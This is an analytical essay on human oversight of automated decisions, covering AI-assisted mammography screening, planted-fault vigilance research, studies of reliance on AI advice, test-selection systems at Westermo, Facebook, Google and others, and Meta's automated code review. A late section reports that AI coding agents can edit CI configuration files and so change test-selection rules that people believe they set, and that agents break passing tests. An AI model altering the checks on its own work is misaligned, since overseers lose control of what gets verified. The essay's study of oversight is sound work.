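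The workload saving depends mainly on where people set the threshold for a second reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists reductions of 38% to 63% and calls the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, modelled two such settings. One would have saved 44% of the workload and missed one cancer that double reading found, while the other would have saved 37% and missed none. Someone still has to choose between the settings, although a difference of one cancer is too small to show that the second is safer.

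### How follow-up made missed cancers countable

The radiologists working with the software found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms:

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

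Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused illness, and it doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A woman who finds a lump sees a doctor whether one radiologist or two read her mammogram, and the diagnosis goes into a cancer registry, so counting these cancers doesn't rely on the software or the radiologists who cleared her. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the software group is 338 / (338 + 82).

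*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers per woman with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the reduced workload, so the procedure narrowly passed. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although the headline of Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, includes "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial shows that halving the readings probably did little or no harm, but it doesn't establish whether women are better off.

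The number of interval cancers only approximates the number of escapes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the rest may have been invisible or not yet there. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook may not appear until the next screening, in which case it isn't counted as an interval cancer. This helps to explain how the software group could have 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Many were small invasive tumours, which doctors would usually want to find early, but the trial has not measured deaths.

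An evaluation of screening software can miss many cancers if it doesn't include follow-up. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, researchers ran software on old mammograms from Norway and looked at the 70% with the lowest scores. This group contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (107 of 5,977), but 34.5% of the interval cancers (625 of 1,812), which were diagnosed between screenings. It contained 9.4% of all the cancers, five times the share calculated from the radiologists' findings alone. The radiologists had also missed the 625 interval cancers, so leaving the group unread would have meant missing another 107, or about one for every 6,700 unread examinations.

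MASAI can't show which part of the procedure helped, because it changed the number of readers, displayed a risk score and marked suspicious areas all at once. The researchers displayed the score partly to counter readers' tendency to miss rare targets. In earlier studies with the same software, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were in the top score group. If that held in the trial, about one in 13 women in that group had a screen-detected cancer, compared with roughly one in 1,250 of the others. A radiologist who knows which group an image belongs to can look harder where cancer is more likely and raise fewer false alarms elsewhere.

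The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk 1%, so they did not simply follow it. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that a person should make the final decision. It shows that people kept false alarms down, but the software did not decide alone in any group, so nobody knows how it would have compared. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they knew which procedure they were using and may have taken more care with the new one.

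### Planting known faults

Airport security staff hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a threat image. Employers get a score for each screener, and the screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

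Evidence for the scoring is fairly good. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average, and the researchers estimated that a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images would catch about 85%. Screeners did better on planted images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats. Some planted images also look artificial, which makes them easier to spot.

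Scoring individuals takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a score based on some number of cases has reliability r₁, then one based on k times as many has

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, 200 would give 0.82 and 400 about 0.9, which is more suitable for decisions about someone's job. When most screeners caught more than 90% of the planted images, their scores were close together, and the airport needed 189 images to reach 0.7. Suppose a test engineer reviews 20 flagged skips a day and about 3% of them are planted, as at the airport. The engineer would take eight months to see 100 planted ones.

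The evidence that planted images make people more vigilant comes from laboratories, because every screener in the airport data received them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one display out of ten. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. It made no clear difference whether the planted displays came in one batch or were spread throughout the session.

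In a later experiment, people searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more of each display, which may explain the result. Planting therefore makes reviewers better at finding the kinds of fault their employer already knows about, but may do little to help them find kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

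The setting matters too. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Most other attempts to reduce these misses have failed or created new problems. Becker and colleagues list several that didn't reduce the effect of rarity, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target removed the effect, but it produced a suspect in every image, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the suspect was a real target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites better results from having two people search together and from giving each searcher different kinds of target, though Becker and colleagues note that another experiment found no benefit from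 double reading.

False feedback has also worked. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, researchers told participants that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. The participants then reported targets more readily and found more of them. However, an employer would struggle to keep deceiving its reviewers for long, and people who report targets more readily tend to raise more false alarms.

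A software company could make realistic planted faults more easily than an airport could, because it can save each wrong skip that a backstop run reveals and later slip it into the review queue. If one case in 40,000 has a real fault, planting faults at a rate of 3% would show the reviewer about 1,200 planted faults for each real one, while adding only 3% to the work. Even if the planted faults kept the reviewer alert, the reviewer would still spend almost all of their time on ordinary cases.

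### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it and look for reasons to agree. If they have to record their own answer first, any disagreement becomes visible and they have to resolve it. The MASAI trial used part of this idea by having radiologists read each image before switching on the software's marks, although they could see its overall risk score from the start. The trial did not compare this with showing the marks immediately.

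In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied 199 people who made choices about meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed a suggestion with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff might look for a way around such a design if their company introduced it.

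Letting people adjust the machine's answer is a weaker safeguard and can make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. More of them chose the model when they were allowed to adjust its estimate, and they felt more confident in the result, but their adjustments lowered accuracy overall. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it less.

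The students had little information beyond the profile, so experts with more might do better. But the students intervened least where the errors were largest, which is a problem for anyone relying on human review to catch the worst errors. People also trusted the model's estimates more because they could change them, which is close to Green's objection that oversight makes a faulty system look safe.

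Overriding a yes-or-no decision helps only if the machine was wrong. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer reverses ten of its decisions. If the machine was wrong in four of those ten, the reviewer corrects four errors and creates six, and accuracy falls to 88%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer's reversals help overall only if more than half of them are right.

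### Explanations and the wider evidence

In the experiment that the EDPS cites, short explanations of wrong advice misled the clinicians, although explanations are supposed to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. This is probably because explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). A plausible explanation of a wrong answer is still persuasive, especially to someone who cannot check it.

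In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

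Results varied widely around these averages. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and results tended to be better in tasks that involved creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a person would now lower accuracy for more decisions. Skitka's students fit the same pattern, because they scored hardly better with their aid than the aid would have scored alone.

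A machine's higher accuracy alone doesn't justify removing people, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a person who prevents one disaster may be worth many small errors. But a company that adds a reviewer for safety should measure the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, since the combination may not be the best of the three.

### Which remedies suit skipped tests

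Extra scrutiny of risky changes suits test selection well, and machines can provide it. For the riskiest 1% of its changes, the online shop could run all 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, which would add about 9% to its testing. Doing this for the riskiest 5%, as in Meta's trial, would add 45%. An engineer could also review those 50 changes a day in about eight hours, at ten minutes each.

MASAI's rule can be applied to test selection, with test runs in place of radiologists' readings. The selector could leave tests with low risk scores until the nightly backstop run, run those with middling scores once, and repeat the riskiest ones under different conditions. The team would learn overnight about defects the selector missed, whereas the Swedish researchers had to wait two years. It would have to keep the backstop run, because follow-up made MASAI's reduction in readings defensible.

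Planted faults and commit-first designs are meant to improve a person's judgement of individual cases, so someone has to look at each case. A developer can't predict the results of 9,000 tests before seeing the selector's list. The shop could still use both designs on the few things people do read, such as the escape report. Once a quarter, a colleague could fill the report with figures from a deliberately weakened selector and see whether the engineer notices. Before opening a real report, the engineer could write down the escape rate they expect and how high it would have to be for them to stop skipping tests.

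Human adjustments need fewer safeguards in testing than in most fields if people only add tests. Adding a test that the selector had skipped wastes at most six seconds, whereas removing one may let a fault through. The shop could let anyone add tests but require a second approval to remove them. The added tests would have to come on top of the budget of 1,000, since otherwise each one would displace a test that the selector had rated more highly.

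## Test-selection systems in use and who controls them

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment for harsh environments, let anyone remove automated tests by hand. Its tests run overnight on networks of 4 to 25 real devices and take about two minutes each on average. As the company added tests, the nightly run stopped finishing before work began at 8 a.m. Staff took tests out, meaning to put them back at weekends, but often forgot them for months. The tests also ran in alphabetical order, so those with names late in the alphabet were the most likely not to run. Strandberg, Sundmark and colleagues write in *Experience Report* that faults sometimes went undetected as a result.

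### Weights that testers can change

Since 2014 Westermo has used a tool called SuiteBuilder to choose the nightly tests. Its designers wanted the weights to be easy to change, and wanted to be able to explain the method to a knowledgeable tester in under 15 minutes. Six small programs, called prioritisers, each score tests from 1 to 10 for a single reason:

| Reason for running a test | Weight |
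|---|---|
| It failed recently | 9.3 |
| Related product code changed | 6.1 |
| Related code in the test framework changed | 6.1 |
| It has not run lately | 4.1 |
| Developers gave this test a fixed priority | 2.6 |
| Developers gave its group a fixed priority | 2.2 |

The final priority is the weighted average of the scores a test receives. If a prioritiser gives a test no score, the average leaves that prioritiser out. Strandberg and colleagues illustrate this with three prioritisers and four tests:

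| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritiser A (weight 9) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Prioritiser B (weight 5) | – | – | 5 | 7 |
| Prioritiser C (weight 2) | – | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Final priority | 5.0 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

For T2 the calculation is (9 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (9 + 2) = 2.6. SuiteBuilder would run T3 first, then T4, T1 and T2, stopping when the selected tests fill the time available. A tester who thinks T4 should come first can see that T3 ranks higher because Prioritiser A favours it and has more than half of the total weight. The tester then knows which weight to dispute.

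The rule for tests that have not run lately keeps reliable tests from dropping out for good. It gives the lowest score to a test that has run three nights in a row and raises the score as the test waits. For example, a test might have no failures in the last three weeks, no related code changes and fixed priorities of 3. With the weights above, its final priority is 1.5 if it has just run three nights in a row, and 3.6 if it has waited long enough to score 10 under this rule. A similar test that failed yesterday gets 5.4 even if it runs every night. Waiting moves a test up the list, but the test may still not run on a night with many recent failures. Strandberg, Afzal and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated System Level Regression Test Prioritization in a Nutshell* that the tool might miss some tests when a branch of the code gets too little testing time.

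The first weights, which staff had worked out from imagined cases, were a mistake. For instance, they ranked a test with changed code and no recent run above a failing test. Testers then kept asking why a test that had failed last night was missing from tonight's run, and after many adjustments they agreed that recent failures mattered most. People noticed the bad selection policy because they were waiting for particular tests. Nobody waits for a test that last failed two years ago, so complaints of this kind will push the weights towards failures that people already know about.

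To look for forgotten tests, Strandberg and colleagues compared every test that had run during a 12-month period with those SuiteBuilder selected in one month. Ninety-seven tests seemed to be missing. Of these, 41 differed from a selected test only in details such as parameter order, 28 were too new to have been selected, and staff had renamed or deliberately removed nine. The other 19 were missing for reasons unrelated to their priority, such as unstable features or duplicate identifiers. Somebody had removed one of these 19 by hand before SuiteBuilder existed and then forgotten it.

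The check took little effort and found real oversights, but a month is a lenient standard. In the fictional example that Strandberg and two other researchers published in 2021, a programming error makes excluded tests wait a month instead of a week, and a tool with that error could have passed this check.

Test specialists spoke favourably of SuiteBuilder in interviews. They said that it made tests harder to forget and that runs now finished on time, though they still had to add new tests by hand. But a syntax error in a newly added test no longer showed up at once, because SuiteBuilder assembled the run in the evening. Westermo added automatic checks that reject such errors.

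Failures also appeared earlier in the night. The first third of the tests produced about 27% of the failures in the 23 months before SuiteBuilder and just over two-thirds in the 23 months after. These figures exclude very short runs and runs where more than 40% of tests failed. With those runs included, the first third produced half of the failures after the change. The measure covers only tests that ran. It also favours SuiteBuilder, because a test that stays broken for a week can fail seven times, and its first failure moves it towards the top of the list for the other six nights.

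### Comparing a learned ranking with a manager's choices

Westermo's testers can calculate a test's priority themselves, but nobody can do that with a ranking that software has learned from data, so people need another way to judge it. *Artificial Intelligence helps making Quality Assurance processes leaner* (Poth, Beck and Riel, 2019) proposes one for the Volkswagen Group, where suites often have thousands or tens of thousands of tests and people run many of them by hand.

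A test manager first marks up to about 100 tests that belong in the next release's run and about 100 that don't. The software learns from these and ranks the rest. While it works, the manager draws a random sample of the remaining tests and decides which of those should run. If the sampled tests the manager wants rank near the top and the others near the bottom, the manager sets the cut-off between them. If the two kinds are mixed, the manager supplies more examples or abandons the tool and selects by hand.

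The manager judges a random sample of tests before seeing the software's answer, as in the experiments on committing to an answer first, although here the purpose was to save time. The sample also shows the manager tests that the software would have skipped. But a small sample is weak evidence, because even if 30 sampled tests all fit the ranking, the software could still be misplacing up to 10% of the suite, or 1,000 tests out of 10,000.

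A more basic problem is that the sample measures agreement with the manager. If the manager underrates a group of tests, the software will learn to underrate them too, and the comparison will show high agreement despite the error.

Poth and colleagues tried the software on past releases from three business areas. They scored each ranking by how early it placed the tests that found faults. A score of 1 is close to perfect, and a random order would be expected to score about 0.5. The best ranking scored 0.93 and the worst 0.53. A manager would have gained almost nothing from the worst ranking, so managers need the option to abandon the tool. The trial didn't test whether they could tell good rankings from bad ones.

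### Learned selection with a full run later

By 2018 Facebook's developers were submitting tens of thousands of changes a week to its mobile code, and each could affect about 10,000 tests. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a selector trained on three months of test results. It estimated how likely each test was to fail, using information such as how often the test had failed before, how often the edited files had changed recently, and how closely the program's build structure connected the test to those files.

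The selector ran every test whose estimate was above a threshold, plus a fixed number of the tests with the highest estimates for each change, so that a change still got some testing when all its estimates were low.

To set these cut-offs, Facebook ran all the potentially affected tests for a random sample of changes at quiet times of day, when it had enough spare machines to cover nearly a quarter of all changes. With the chosen cut-offs, the selector ran fewer than a third of the tests and halved the machine capacity needed for testing. It caught over 95% of failing tests and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because one failing test is enough to expose a faulty change.

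The 99.9% is better read as an estimate, though Machalica and colleagues call these figures guarantees. By the rule of three, showing that a selector misses no more than one faulty change in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 faulty changes without a miss. Facebook calibrated the selector on one week of results. If it had 30,000 changes that week and sampled a quarter of them, 40% of the sample would have had to be faulty to reach 3,000.

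Facebook retrained its test selector every week. If the new version met criteria people had set, such as catching 90% of failing tests while running fewer than 30% of all tests, it replaced the old one without anyone's approval. Otherwise the system notified an engineer to deal with the problem. Machalica and colleagues wanted to reduce maintenance work and the chance that someone would degrade the selector by mistake.

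This arrangement depends on accurate measurement. Flaky failures were about four times as common as real ones at Facebook, so engineers reran each failing test up to ten times before counting the failure. In an experiment, they trained a selector without this step. When they also evaluated it on the uncorrected results, it appeared to catch a larger share of failures than it really did, however many tests it ran. A weekly check based on those results could have approved a poor selector.

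Every few hours, Facebook ran all its tests on the latest version of the code, including any it had skipped earlier, and it released apps only from versions that had passed. Wrongly skipping a test therefore wasted developers' time but did not let faults the tests could detect reach users.

Google's scheduler, described by Kondareddy and colleagues, also relies on a later full run. About every 20 minutes, it finds the tests that recent changes could affect, ranks them by how likely they are to start failing, and runs the highest-ranked ones. People set how many tests it runs. All the affected tests run in the next full cycle, so skipped tests are only delayed. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

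With a quarter of the tests, the scheduler found 85% of breaking changes, compared with 56% for a random quarter. A random choice does this well because many changes break several tests at once. If a change breaks b tests, the chance that a random quarter includes at least one is about

1 − 0.75^b

which is 25% for one broken test, 58% for three and 94% for ten. Random selection mostly misses changes that break only a few tests, and most of Google's breaking changes break fewer than ten. The scheduler learns little about these, because Google leaves the smallest breakages out of its training data, where the blame is least reliable.

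Google's software looks for the change that caused a failure by rerunning the test on earlier versions of the code. It can reverse a change automatically only if the change broke at least ten tests, so it leaves more of the small breakages to developers. That is reasonable if small breakages do less harm, but the number of broken tests is an imperfect guide to harm, since a wrong shipping charge might break only one test.

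Outsiders should treat some of Google's figures with care. The model that Kondareddy and colleagues evaluated used more information than the one in production. They also give two conflicting figures for how rare breakages are, one in a million and one in 40,000, and their totals imply a third, about one in 15,600. The figures may measure different things, such as tests that have just broken and tests that are still broken, but the researchers don't reconcile them.

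Google's descriptions differ on whether it skips tests before a change is merged into the shared code. Kondareddy and colleagues say that Google uses learned selection at this stage. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), a later Google paper on automatic repair, says that the same platform runs all the tests that depend on a change. Google may have changed the system, or the later description may be simplified. A developer who took the later description literally would not suspect that the platform had skipped a relevant test.

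### A budget that misses most failures

A selector's headline result may not describe the setting that a company uses. Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration*, present T-TS, which the company T-Technologies uses to test a mobile app. It ranks tests from the history of each test and each changed file, paying special attention to changed files that are close to the test in the project's folders. Their summary reports that T-TS catches over 95% of failures with 15% of the tests. In daily use, however, the company runs at most 50 tests per change, or 0.8%:

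| Method | Tests run | Failing tests caught | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 100% | All | 202 minutes |
| Earlier tool | 43% | 21% | 19.5 minutes |
| T-TS, up to 50 tests | 0.8% | 26% | 6.9 minutes |
| T-TS, larger selection | 15% | 95% | 36.2 minutes |

The company saves 29 minutes per change but doesn't detect about three-quarters of failing tests until the nightly run of the whole suite. This can be a sensible trade. Developers get an answer in seven minutes, and the selected tests probably catch more than 26% of faulty changes, since many changes break more than one test. But the largest projects receive up to 100 changes a day, and when the nightly run fails, someone has to work out which change caused it.

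Plyusnin and colleagues chose a budget of 50 tests because that was roughly the average number of failing tests per change over two months. That average does not measure how many missed failures the company can tolerate. On past data, the same budget caught 60% of failures by one of their figures and 47% by another, so a manager who approved it on that evidence would have expected it to catch about twice as many failures as it does.

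Quality-assurance staff can change the T-TS budget, using a dashboard that shows recall and the number of failures found overnight, along with alerts about anomalies. They have less information about tests that T-TS excludes for other reasons. It drops tests with a history of instability and tests from parts of the program far from the change. Plyusnin and colleagues acknowledge that the second rule may exclude tests that would fail.

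The most surprising row is the one for the earlier tool, which engineers had built from their own rules and from records of which code each test exercises. It selected 43% of the tests but caught only 21% of the failing ones, while a random 43% should catch about 43%. Either the tool was worse than chance or the figures are wrong. There is some reason to suspect the figures, because 43% of a 202-minute suite should take nearly an hour and a half, not under 20 minutes. Plyusnin and colleagues compare T-TS with the earlier tool without commenting on either oddity.

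### Skipping only tests that a change cannot affect

Learned selectors miss some failures by design. Another approach, usually called safe selection, is meant to skip a test only if the change cannot affect its result. The simplest version uses the build structure, which records the dependencies between parts of a program. At Facebook this still left about 10,000 tests per change, and Google found as early as 2012 that it didn't reduce testing enough.

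Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, describe a finer method for Python code. Their tool, NameRTS, starts from the names of functions and variables that a test uses. It looks up all code defined under those names, then the names that code uses, and so on. If it reaches any code that has changed, it selects the test. Because different functions can share a name, the search can include code unrelated to the test. The tool then removes some branches of the search, partly by using records of which functions each test called in earlier runs.

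They evaluated three tools on 500 changes from ten open-source projects. A change counted as safe if the tool selected every test file that the change affected:

| Tool | Test files skipped | Changes handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS, an earlier tool | 28.4% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP, a cautious comparison tool | 7.4% | 100% |

NameRTS failed on two changes. In one, an earlier test had left data in memory, so a later test skipped a function it would otherwise have called, and NameRTS wrongly treated the test as not depending on that function. In the other, an external library called the project's code, and NameRTS doesn't analyse libraries. With two failures in 500, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, even if the changes were independent.

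Whether a selector is "safe" thus depends on assumptions about the program. Wang and colleagues also don't track code that a program writes and runs while operating, though this caused no misses in their data. They excluded changes that touched no Python source files, so the 99.6% doesn't cover a change to a configuration file alone. Even a selector that never skips an affected test can't find a fault that no existing test checks for.

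However, an unsafe skip is often harmless, because most tests that a change affects still pass. Human control is easier here because people can state the assumptions and check them. An engineer can check whether the shop's program relies on callbacks from an outside library far more easily than whether 9,000 particular skips are right.

On matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, the test-selection tool BabelRTS skipped 97.6% of test files but was safe for only 14% of changes, because it looked for the code in the project's main folder and matplotlib keeps it in a subfolder. A manager looking at machine costs would have seen a large saving. Anyone who compared that saving with the tool's savings on other projects, mostly under 20%, would have had good reason to investigate.

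### Selection when AI agents write the code

AI coding agents increase the number of code changes, and vendors now sell test selection as a remedy. CloudBees (2026) announced a product that it said "brings control" to the surge of AI-generated code. Its announcement leads with up to 80% faster testing, 40% shorter builds and 2,000 developer hours saved a month. These figures all measure savings, which a company could also get by skipping tests at random.

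Some agents now use their own test selectors. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system that rewrites programs to run faster and, after each attempt, runs only the tests whose recorded coverage includes the edited code. This cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%, depending on the program, and, according to the paper, missed no regressions. Machalica and colleagues had warned against assuming this, because coverage is recorded before the edit, and even a small edit can change which code a test runs. *TDAD* (2026) presents a tool that tells an agent which tests to check before it submits a change. Without the tool, an ordinary agent broke an average of 6.5 previously passing tests per patch, so agents need some such check. But a developer who sees that a finished patch passed its tests may not know which tests the software skipped.

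Selectors also depend on somebody writing the tests. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 50.4% of the agents' changes to tested code left the tests unchanged. This may be improving, since *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that touched a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025. If new code arrives without tests, a selector can still catch 95% of the failures that a full run would reveal, but the full run will reveal a shrinking share of the faults.

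Past failures are also least informative for new code. *FastCI* (2026) describes a scheduler for testing the software that trains language models. For each changed file, the scheduler calculates how often a test failed in earlier runs when that file had changed, and uses the highest of these rates. A file with no history has a rate of zero, so when an agent adds a new module, the order of the tests depends only on how unstable each test has been.

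In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) train a test selector on which tests developers edited together with which code, rather than on past failures. The idea is that people who change a function usually update its tests. On three large projects, including one at BMW, this worked nearly as well as learning from failures, and flaky tests could not corrupt the training data. The method needs changes that include both code and tests, which made up between 25% and 75% of changes in the projects they examined. Agents that update tests about half of the time would therefore still supply plenty of examples, though it is less clear whether they edit the right tests.

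Their selector uses no measurements of individual developers, partly because of privacy law and the rules of works councils, which represent employees. People other than the engineers who built the selector therefore limit what it may learn from, which is a form of control the other selectors lack. This is closer to the outside approval that Green wants for government algorithms than anything at Facebook or Google is.

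Agents can also edit the rules for selecting tests. Many projects keep the instructions for their CI system in YAML files, which can determine which tests run and when. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined 8,031 proposed changes in which agents had modified YAML files. Not all of these files control testing, but when an agent edits one that does, it can change a policy that people believe they have set. A company could require a person to approve every edit to these few files, which would be far less work than reviewing the decisions to skip tests.

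*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta uses a language model to write new tests for risky code changes. The tests are designed to fail if a change alters the program's behaviour. Software then filters out likely false alarms, which reduces the number that people must review by 70%. Engineers rarely read the tests. They only say whether they meant to change the behaviour, which rerunning the tests cannot determine.

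### Whether anyone notices a bad policy

The recall figures for learned selectors compare the selected tests with a full run of the same suite, so they leave out faults that the full run would also miss. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) calls the wider problem survivorship bias, because engineers design and tune testing tools using the faults those tools already catch. A company could partly correct for this by tracing each fault customers report and checking whether a skipped test, or any test, would have found it.

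The papers say even less about the people in charge. Each system gives somebody a way to discover that its policy is bad:

| System | Who can change the policy | What could alert them |
|---|---|---|
| SuiteBuilder | The test team, through the weights | An expected test is missing |
| Volkswagen proposal | The test manager, through the cut-off | The ranking disagrees with a random sample |
| Facebook's selector | Engineers, through the criteria | The weekly model fails its criteria |
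| Google's scheduler | Engineers, through the number of tests | The later full run finds what it missed |
| T-TS | Quality-assurance staff, through the budget | The dashboard or an alert |
| NameRTS | Developers, by adding names it should follow | A comparison with a full run |

None of these papers reports an experiment on whether the alert works. Westermo's testers noticed that failing tests were missing, but nobody recorded how long this took them or what they overlooked. Facebook's system notified an engineer when a new model didn't meet the criteria, but Machalica and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether the engineer fixed the model or relaxed the criteria. T-Technologies may have used a selector that did worse than chance.

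There would usually be enough data to detect a drop in a selector's recall. If recall fell from 95% to 70%, a random sample containing 100 real failures would include about 30 misses instead of five, a difference far too large to be chance. At Facebook's rate of sampling, it should not take long to collect that much evidence.

The company could test how staff respond to the evidence by deliberately weakening the selector, as in the drill suggested for the shop's escape report. If it ran the drill on live changes and kept the full runs in place, it could count the days until somebody asks about the falling recall, and the days until they change the budget or switch the selector off.

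## Systems in use that decide what people need not review

Meta has begun to skip human review of some code changes, much as test selectors skip tests. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets the changes it rates safest into the shared code and sends the rest to people. Hospitals have mostly done the opposite with prescriptions, interrupting the doctor whenever software finds a possible problem.

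Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The amount of code in each human-submitted change also roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

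### Scoring the risk of a change

RADAR relies on the Diff Risk Score, which Meta also uses to decide which changes get an extra reviewer. The score estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident, meaning a serious fault that affects users. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident. The model reads a change's title, test plan and edited code, and the score is the probability it gives to the label "incident". An earlier model instead used about a dozen measurements, such as the number of files edited and whether those files had been involved in incidents before.

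They tested both models on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents:

| Changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the earlier model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score is much better at ranking changes by risk than at predicting whether any one of them will cause an incident. Even among the 10% scored riskiest, only about one change in 140 caused an incident. The half scored safest still caused about 35 incidents, or one per 2,600 changes, and those changes had gone through Meta's normal human review.

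Meta first used such scores to relax its code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it had blocked changes to avoid incidents. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares a risk model with a list of the riskiest parts of the code drawn up by experts. On past data, the experts' list would have blocked 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, while the model would have caught 60.8% of incidents by blocking the same number of changes.

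According to Meta (2025), the score had 19 uses by August 2025, including selecting builds and tests. If the model underestimates the risk of a change, the same error could remove both the change's human reviewer and some of its tests.

### How a change gets in without a reviewer

RADAR's rules depend on who or what wrote the change. Many changes come from RACER, an AI tool that follows written instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A RACER change has to pass these steps to go in without human review:

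1. The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and a minimum number of changes that went in.
2. The runbook must be within its daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
3. The change must not touch certain kinds of code, such as open-source code or code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
4. Its risk score must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on an approved list.
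5. A language model must place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
6. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

For changes that people write, the default limit is the safest 5%. The author can merge a change that passes and have a colleague review it afterwards, and changes that pass stricter checks can skip that later review. The loosest rules apply to programs that make the same mechanical edit throughout the code. People approve such a program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the language model.

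Requiring a clean record is a weak test for runbooks that make few changes. A runbook capped at ten changes a day can make at most 600 in 60 days. By the rule of three, 600 changes without an incident rule out only incident rates above 0.5%, more than twice Meta's average of about 0.2%. A runbook with that average rate would have a 30% chance of making 600 changes without an incident. For a runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day, 60 days without an incident is very strong evidence of a low incident rate.

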